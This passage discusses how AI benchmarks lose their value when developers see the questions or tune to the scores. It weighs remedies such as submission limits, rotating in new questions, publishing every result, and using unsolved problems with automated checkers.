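A secret test can lose its value because developers learn from its scores or because they see its questions. For most tests of commercial models, seeing the questions is the greater risk, because a single run through a developer's servers can reveal all of them. Scores reveal much less. A total score on 290 problems has only 291 possible values, so it carries about as much information as eight yes/no answers, and even the 127 FrontierMath runs together would carry no more than about 1,000 answers' worth. The voting attack from the Kaggle section would not work either, because random guesses at these problems are almost never right.

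Limits on submissions mainly reduce how much developers learn from scores. They work well when entrants hand over their systems, as on Kaggle, although Baidu's team showed that people can evade them with extra accounts. They are much less effective when a test runs through a developer's servers, because the first permitted run exposes the questions.

Replacing the questions regularly deals with that exposure. LiveBench, one of the benchmarks in the winner's-curse table, adds new questions over time and draws many of them from recently published material. A model can't have trained on questions written after its training ended. Organisers can also publish retired questions so that outsiders can check them for errors.

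New questions are expensive to write, however. Even GSM1k's school-level problems cost about $180,000, and research-level mathematics problems take far more skill to write. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how anyone can create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. New questions can also be harder or easier than the old ones, as the ImageNet replication showed, so a model's score may change even if the model has not.

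In January 2026, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index dropped three tests that AI companies often cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The company had released eight more numbered versions by November. Scores from January and November therefore can't be compared directly. The company now also publishes a Progress Index that places models released since November 2022 on a single scale.

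Requiring developers to publish every result would make selective reporting harder. For example, ARC Prize's table for Astra lists twelve scores, from 17.5% to 99.9%, and someone who saw only the highest would not know how much it depended on the harness. Publication gives developers a little more feedback, but on a large test this does little harm. The requirement can't reveal private runs on a public test, which a developer can repeat as often as it likes, and it doesn't address leaked questions.

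Another option is to use problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer to leak. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, a program checks whether a proposed solution works. One problem, for example, requires a general way to construct graphs with a certain property. Epoch AI charges for the checking programs but promises to offer them to everyone on the same terms, in contrast to OpenAI's exclusive access to the original benchmark. The approach works only for problems whose solutions a program can verify. It also can't distinguish between models that solve none of them, and each problem stops being useful as a test once someone publishes a solution.
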